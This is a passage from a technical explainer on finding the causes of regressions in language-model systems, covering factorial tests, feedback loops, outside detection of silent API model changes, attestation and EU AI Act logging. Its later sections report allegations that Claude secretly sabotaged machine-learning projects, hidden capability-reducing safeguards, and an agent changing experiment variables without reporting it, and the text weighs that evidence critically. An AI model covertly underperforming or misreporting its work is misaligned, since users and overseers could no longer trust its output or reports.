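Their figure for single tests makes them look weaker than they are. Of 515 combinations of task and replacement that had an effect at some point, testing the replacement alone found only 59. But the total of 5,280 runs fits a design that tested only the first replacement in each order by itself. With two orders per task, that design would have tested at most 440 of the 1,100 combinations alone, so single tests could not have found many of the missed effects.

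The DAAF method uses these runs to train a predictor that reads a new failed run and recommends a replacement, without replaying anything. Its first choice was an acceptable repair in 81% of 83 new failures, compared with 41% for a language model that read the same trace. Applying DAAF's recommendation fixed 63% of the failures, while rerunning the unchanged agent fixed 12%. Adding a reworded prompt instruction, which had worked well with other replacements in training, raised the share of failures fixed to 82%.

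### Repairs that look useless or harmful

A repair can appear to do nothing because a later part of the system discards its result. Suppose the refund team improves its search so that the page about the shop's own goods comes third in the results, but the harness passes only the first two pages to the model. The answers won't change, and the team may wrongly conclude that search wasn't a problem.

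*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes a similar problem in an investment program that contains no language model. One part detects the state of the market, another generates possible future returns, and a third chooses investments. The detector was poor, yet replacing its output with perfect information about the market's state made no measurable difference. The generator preserved only 29% of the difference in average returns between good markets and crises, so it may have discarded most of the benefit of better detection. Replacing the generator's output with clean data did improve the results.

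Alzahrani therefore records a repair with no visible effect as "unresolved" whenever a later part could be hiding the effect. The refund team should do the same and test the search again after fixing the harness.

Correcting only one of two errors can also make a result worse. In *From Outcomes to Components*, Ye and Hu (2026) asked language models to repair faulty databases by choosing which rows to change and how to change them. They then ran each repair four ways, pairing either the model's rows or the correct rows with either the model's change or the correct change. In 17 of 108 repairs, using the correct change on the model's rows increased the damage. In all 17, the model had selected rows that didn't need repair. In one case, the model chose too many rows and cut amounts by 7.7% instead of the correct 25.4%, so the smaller cut had limited the damage.

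Rolling back a single change can also mislead if either the old or the new version compensates for a fault. A team that sees errors rise after a rollback shouldn't assume the change it undid was harmless. It should test the rollback together with the other changes.

### Testing fewer combinations

With n changes, there are 2ⁿ combinations of old and new versions. The refund team's eight combinations required 8,000 graded answers. At the same 1,000 questions per combination, ten changes would require 1,024 combinations and more than a million graded answers.

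The team can use fewer questions per combination, because every answer helps to estimate every effect. But estimating an interaction takes about four times as many answers as estimating a single change's average effect of the same size, because the interaction estimate combines four error rates, each from a quarter of the data. The team still has to build and run all 1,024 systems.

Records of individual answers can shorten the list before testing starts. For the 45 negative flips in which the search returned the same passages as before, the team needs to test only the four combinations of P and M.

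A fractional design tests a selected part of the combinations. The savings can be large, but a poor selection gives misleading results. Suppose the refund team tests only R, P and M individually and all three together, with error rates of 5%, 4%, 4% and 9%. It estimates the effect of the index by comparing the average rate with and without it:

(5 + 9)/2 − (4 + 4)/2 = 3 points

The index now looks like the most harmful change, although it really adds 1 point. In these four tests, the index is new exactly when P and M are both old or both new, so the design mixes the effect of the index with the interaction between P and M.

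With more changes, a team can test only some of the combinations, chosen so that it can still estimate the effect of each change and the interaction between each pair separately. Five changes then take 16 combinations instead of 32, and ten take 128 instead of 1,024. These fractional designs assume that interactions among three or more changes are small. Lukassen and colleagues plan to add fractional designs to CAFE but haven't yet.

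Another option, which Yuan, Liu and colleagues chose, is to sample random orders. The team starts from the old system, adds the changes one by one in a random order, measures the error rate after each step, and repeats this with other orders. For ten changes, 20 orders take at most 182 different combinations, because all the orders share the same start and end. The average effect of adding each change approximates its Shapley value. The team should also check the individual steps for interactions, such as the new model adding 4 points to the error rate only when the new prompt is already there.

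### Releases that keep changes separable

A team can collect much of this evidence while it releases the changes. Staggering the release dates helps but isn't enough, because it left half of the refund team's combinations untested.

The team could instead give each change to an independently chosen random half of sessions. All eight combinations would run at the same time, with one eighth of the sessions in each. With about 4,000 graded answers in total, the team would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point interaction. Because the combinations run on the same days with similar customers, a sale or a holiday can't explain the difference. Changes that overlap without random assignment are much harder to separate, as Anthropic found with Claude in 2025 and 2026.

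Some combinations may be unusable, for example if the new prompt relies on a tool that the old model can't call. The team should exclude these in advance and accept that it can't measure those interactions. If it suspects a change could do serious harm, it can start with a much smaller share than half, but will then wait longer for an answer.

### Feedback loops

All these methods work only on changes that a team can switch on and off. But in a feedback loop, the system's output becomes part of its later input, so errors can grow without any new release.

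Suppose the shop turns each day's answers into help pages and adds them to the index overnight. A wrong answer on Monday becomes a page that the assistant may find on Tuesday. In a simple model of this loop, the error rate on day t is

eₜ = a + b × eₜ₋₁

Here a is the rate of errors from other sources, and b is how many extra errors each of yesterday's errors causes. If a is 4% and b is 0.5, and the assistant starts at 4%, the rate rises to 6%, 7% and 7.5% on the following days and levels off at a/(1 − b) = 8%. The rate passes 7% even though no one changed anything that day. If b were 0.75, the rate would level off at 16%. If b reached 1, errors would keep growing until something outside the model limited them.

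A loop also delays the full effect of a fix. Suppose the team halves the errors from other sources, so that a falls from 4% to 2%. The error rate will eventually fall from 8% to 4%, but on the first day it falls only to 6%, because the faulty pages from earlier days are still in the index. A team that judged the fix after one day would think it half as effective as it is.

Halpern restricts the definition of actual causation to systems without feedback, in which no factor can affect itself. A team can still apply the definition if it treats each day's index and each day's answer as separate factors. Monday's answer affects Tuesday's index, which affects Tuesday's answer, and no link points backwards in time. With dated snapshots of the index, an investigator can follow the loop as a chain of daily steps.

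To measure the loop's effect, the team can copy the current index, remove the pages the assistant wrote, and ask the same questions with both versions. In the example, the error rate would fall from 8% to 4%. The team can do this only if it recorded which pages came from the assistant. OpenAI's goblins spread partly through a slower loop of this kind, in which one model's outputs entered the training data of the next.

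The people running a system can be part of a loop too. If staff edit the prompt whenever complaints rise, most edits will follow unusually bad days. The next day will often be better by chance, so even useless edits will seem to work. Applying each edit to a random half of sessions avoids this error.

### Gradual drift

Sometimes answers get worse over months, and no single date stands out. The shop's staff may have edited a few policy pages every day, or customers may have started asking harder questions. The team can separate these explanations by running both the old and new systems on both the old and new questions, which is called a factorial test. The figures below are invented.

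| | Questions from January | Questions from June |
|---|---|---|
| System from January | 4% wrong | 7% wrong |
| System from June | 4% wrong | 7% wrong |

Here the system hasn't become worse at answering either set, so the rise comes entirely from a change in the questions. For example, customers may now be buying more from outside sellers. No rollback would help, so the team would have to improve the assistant. For the test to be fair, graders must judge each answer against the policy and order data that the system had during the replay.

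If the June system does worse on both sets, the team can run the same questions on the snapshots from the months between. If errors jump between two snapshots, that narrows the search to the edits made between them. If errors rise a little with every snapshot, there may be no single edit to undo. The team can test related edits as a group, for example by restoring all the January pages about outside sellers at once.

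## When the records belong to different companies

The refund team's record lists the provider's serving hardware and software as "unknown". If the provider changed them in the same week that the index, prompt and model changed, the team would have to detect the change from outside or wait for the provider to disclose it.

### Who holds which part

Suppose the shop uses support-model through a cloud host, as some companies use Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Four parties then hold different parts of the record of the headphones answer.

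| Part of the record | Model provider | Cloud host | Shop | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | Yes | No | No | No |
| Serving software and hardware | Mostly | Mostly the hardware and routing | No | No |
| Prompt version and index snapshot | No | No | Yes | No |
| Full text sent to the model | Perhaps, for a limited time | If logging is on | Yes | Only the question |
| Whether the answer was wrong | Only if someone reports it | Only if someone reports it | If staff check it | Often |

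The provider can compare requests from thousands of customers, so it could find a fault that affects 0.8% of them. The shop alone would see too few cases. But the provider doesn't know that the shop allows 30 days for returns, so it can't tell that the 14-day answer is wrong.

The provider may also delete its copy of a request before anyone asks about it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood on 22 May 2026. OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. A shop that reports a bad answer two months later may therefore have to supply the full text itself.

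### What the provider discloses

Model IDs reveal the version if the customer avoids aliases. The table lists other information that Ansari found in the vendors' documentation.

| Vendor | Tokens and reasoning | Location | Signed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Counts of input, output, cached and reasoning tokens; reasoning in full, summarized or omitted | A setting for US or global processing | Yes |
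| OpenAI | Count of reasoning tokens; summaries of the reasoning | A region for each project, for eligible accounts | No |
| Google Vertex AI | Token counts; full reasoning only in its web console | The regional endpoint that the customer chooses | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | Whatever the model's own provider reports | Logs of requests routed across regions | None of its own |

The location fields record where a request was admitted and routed. As Ansari points out, they don't identify the hardware that ran it. A customer could have had a complete set of these fields in August 2025 without learning that Anthropic had sent a request to the wrong group of servers.

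### Detecting a change from outside

The simplest way to detect a silent change is to ask the same test questions every day and compare the scores, but this gets expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

A second approach compares the text of the answers, so nobody has to mark them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a reference model and from the service under test. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. Then

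distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the distance between them should be close to zero. To find out how large the distance could be by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate it each time.

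With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as compression or watermarking at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. For a closed model, an outsider can use the service's own earlier answers as the reference. This can reveal a change, but not which version was intended.

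Using token probabilities makes the test even cheaper, because one probability contains more information than one word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token of output, and record the logarithms of the probabilities the service returns. They average these over several requests and check whether the averages have changed by more than chance would explain. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

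They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services. Most of these changes are unconfirmed. Two of the providers they contacted didn't reply, and two declined to share details. The method also works only where the service returns probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on the model gateway OpenRouter did so.

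### One test, step by step

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the text of the output. Their method, B3IT, uses prompts for which a model has two almost equally good first tokens. If d is the difference between the two tokens' scores inside the model and T is the temperature, the first token's share is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When two tokens have the same score, each appears half the time. Suppose an update leaves one score 0.01 higher than the other. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token's share rises only to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%.

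The test works as follows:

1. Send many one-token prompts to the service, three times each, at the lowest temperature.
2. Keep five prompts that produced more than one first token.
3. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record how often each token appears. This is the reference.
4. At every later check, send each prompt three times.
5. For each prompt, add up the differences between the old and new shares of every token, and halve the total. Average the result over the five prompts.
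6. Report a change if the average stays below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four.

For example, if a prompt originally gave two tokens equally often and now gives the first one all three times, its distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. An unchanged model would give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, so this result on one prompt is only weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would each give one token all three times by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks.

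Hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. On nine small models that the researchers had altered in known ways, B3IT had an average AUC of 0.9, meaning that a check of an altered model gave a larger distance than a check of an unaltered one about 90% of the time. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.88 but would cost $67 a year.

The researchers also checked 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January, the company had begun sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

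B3IT found suitable prompts on about three quarters of the services in a larger survey, which covered only inexpensive ones. The method would be hard to use on a model like GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons before answering and doesn't let customers set the temperature. An alarm also doesn't mean that answers have become worse, so the refund team would respond to one by rerunning its 1,000 questions.

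### When only some requests change

These tests work best when a change affects every request. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a check with 15 requests has an 11% chance of including at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992¹⁵).

Several newer methods look for partial changes, mainly to catch resellers that secretly use a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of requests that a reseller diverts. It ignores changes in reasoning effort, because a reseller that charges by the token doesn't profit from them. Lower reasoning effort was one cause of Claude Code's decline, so a test designed to catch fraud can miss a change that matters to users.

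Honest providers can also cause false alarms because they use different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by correcting for any shift that affects all the answers, then counting the individual answers that the claimed model would still be very unlikely to give.

Some resellers appear to sell something other than what they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers and found that the outputs one of them sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own service. According to the paper, passing such a test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

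### An audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

Users can also search their own logs. The largest published audit from Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 covers 6,852 session files, with 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April. InfoQ credits it to Stella Laurenzo. The version that benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* begins with a note that Claude produced the report from the user's data.

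The table compares its main findings with the three causes in Anthropic's account, which took effect on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April.

| Finding in the audit | Does Anthropic's account bear it out? |
|---|---|
| Claude's reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February | No, because the first cause began on 4 March |
| Reasoning stayed short in March, at about 600 characters | Partly, since Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March |
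| Claude read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February, 2.8 until 7 March and 2.0 until 23 March | Partly, but most of the drop came too early |
| The user interrupted Claude about twice as often after 23 March | Plausibly, since the caching bug began on 26 March |
| Claude Code hid the text of its reasoning from early March | Anthropic mentions a change to how it displayed reasoning, but treats it as separate |
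| Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy | No. Anthropic denies intentionally degrading its models |

InfoQ concludes that the reported symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates support a weaker conclusion. The audit's data end two weeks before the third cause began and include only a week of the second. Anthropic's account confirms that Claude Code got worse in March, but it doesn't confirm the larger decline that the audit found in February.

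That earlier decline may have had other causes. The user's work changed, from at most three sessions at a time in February to more than five in early March, across more projects. Also, after the text was hidden, the audit could only estimate the length of each block of reasoning from the length of its attached signature. The two lengths had correlated closely (0.971) in 7,146 earlier examples, but a change in the signature's format would have made the estimates unreliable.

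One of the audit's most striking figures is weak evidence. A script that searched for phrases such as "good stopping point", as signs that Claude was trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, found 173 matches after 8 March and none before. The user had added each phrase to the script after an incident, so it was bound to match the later sessions better.

Some evidence supports the claim that Claude reasoned too little. A user on the forum Hacker News supplied IDs for five conversations, and Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied from the account bcherny. Anthropic's data showed that every request had used high effort, but Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. This feature isn't among the three causes in Anthropic's later account.

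The exchange worked because the IDs connected the user's record of which facts were false to Anthropic's record of how much the model had reasoned. Without such a connection, each side can doubt the other. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

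The audit called for Anthropic to report the number of reasoning tokens even when their text is hidden. According to Ansari, Anthropic's documentation listed such a count in May, so users no longer need to estimate it from signatures.

### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a restriction on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building systems for training them. For risky requests in cybersecurity and biology, Fable openly handed the work to a weaker model. In the system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for AI development would "not be visible to the user". Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which lists three ways to make Fable less effective:

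- changing the prompt
- using steering vectors, which shift the numbers a model computes internally
- adding a small set of extra trained weights

A customer's record would not have helped anyone spot any of these. It would have contained a worse answer, but with the usual model name and the prompt as the customer sent it.

Anthropic imposed the restriction to avoid speeding up developers who were willing to break its terms by using Claude to build competing models. According to Fortune (2026), it estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what users ask or tell them that it won't. The small percentage also did little to reassure AI researchers, because most of the affected requests would come from them.

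Anthropic soon told WIRED that it would make the safeguards visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, but it kept the restriction itself.

### The sabotage claims of November 2026

In late November, several developers claimed that Claude was secretly sabotaging their machine learning projects. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes one developer's comparison of a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini had trained for 4,000. The developer also had Gemini inspect other projects, and it reported "active decisions" by Claude to slow down the tools.

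Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied on X that Claude was not trained to sabotage work, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) also reported. He said that Claude makes mistakes that other agents may find, and attributed some cases to excessive caution. He acknowledged that Anthropic had used hidden safeguards for two days in June.

The public evidence doesn't establish sabotage. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) found screenshots and secondhand reports, but no full traces or repeatable experiments. According to Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), when Xinya Du corrected one experiment, the gap between the models shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant. The correction removes one of the stronger pieces of evidence for a large gap, though it doesn't prove there was no gap.

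Some developers had also confronted Claude until it admitted sabotage. Breunig points out that models usually apologize under pressure, even for good decisions. Models are also poor at predicting what influences their own answers, so such an admission is weak evidence.

Bad results can have less sinister explanations. Anthropic had announced that it limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, to about the level of Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 also openly passes requests on a small set of topics in this area to Opus 5. Anthropic said the training changes didn't affect related skills, such as agentic coding and traditional machine learning research, and that it doesn't alter those skills while serving the model. Breunig also describes Claude changing several variables in an experiment after an offhand remark, without mentioning the changes. Instructions to change one thing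 at a time mostly fixed this. GPT and GLM models had similar problems.

A better test would be to give Claude the same programming task many times, with and without signs that the code is for language model research. If Claude did worse only when the purpose was visible, that would suggest a hidden safeguard or a learned reluctance. If it did equally badly either way, limited skill would be the more likely explanation. Publishing the complete traces would let others check which edits caused the damage, but not whether Anthropic intended it.

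### What a signed record proves

Disputes like these are partly about trust, since outsiders can't check what Anthropic runs. Attestations could help. These are cryptographically signed statements about what someone ran or used, which others can check. A provider can produce one by running the model in a protected area of a chip. The chip computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key. The customer verifies the signature with the chip maker's public key, then compares the hash with the one the provider has published.

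None of the four vendors in Ansari's study offered customers this for their model services.

| Kind of proof | Availability in Ansari's study |
|---|---|
| Attestation that a model ran in protected hardware | Google, Amazon and Nvidia have the underlying technology, but none of the four vendors' model services expose it |
| A certificate tying each answer to its input and the model's weights | None |
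| A mathematical proof that a given model computed the answer | None, because such proofs take too much computation for large models |
| A signature on reasoning or tool calls | Anthropic signs reasoning, and Google signs reasoning and tool calls |

The existing signatures let Anthropic or Google check that a customer hasn't altered the model's earlier reasoning before sending it back, but they don't let an outsider verify which model produced the reasoning. Ansari rates this kind of signing as deployable today, but a second rater was one step more cautious.

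Even a complete attestation doesn't show what caused an error. If both headphones answers came with signed records, the signatures would prove that the correct answer came from support-model-0115 and the wrong one from support-model-0302, and that nobody had altered the records since. The team would still have to test combinations of the model, prompt and index to find out which caused the error.

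A signature can also be valid when the software is faulty or the record is wrong. During Anthropic's compiler problem in 2025, an attestation could have been valid because the servers were running the software that engineers had deployed. And if the shop's harness copies the wrong index name into a record before signing it, the signature will still verify.

Attestation would be most useful for ruling things out. If the hash of the serving software was the same in both weeks, the refund team could rule out an update to that software. The team could then replace part of the "unknown" entry in its record with something it can check.

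### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognize risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in use. The system's provider and the organization using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

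These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The required logs could support a diagnosis, but the Act doesn't guarantee it. It specifies minimum contents, including the times of use and the database searched, only for certain biometric identification systems. For other systems, it doesn't explicitly require a prompt hash, an index snapshot or the version of the model that responded. A hiring tool's log could therefore show that its rejections doubled in May without showing what had changed. The refund assistant probably isn't high-risk, so the shop wouldn't have to keep these logs.

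The Act may help more through contracts. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A company building a hiring tool could use that agreement to ask its model supplier for fixed versions, request IDs that both sides keep, and notice of changes to how the model is served.
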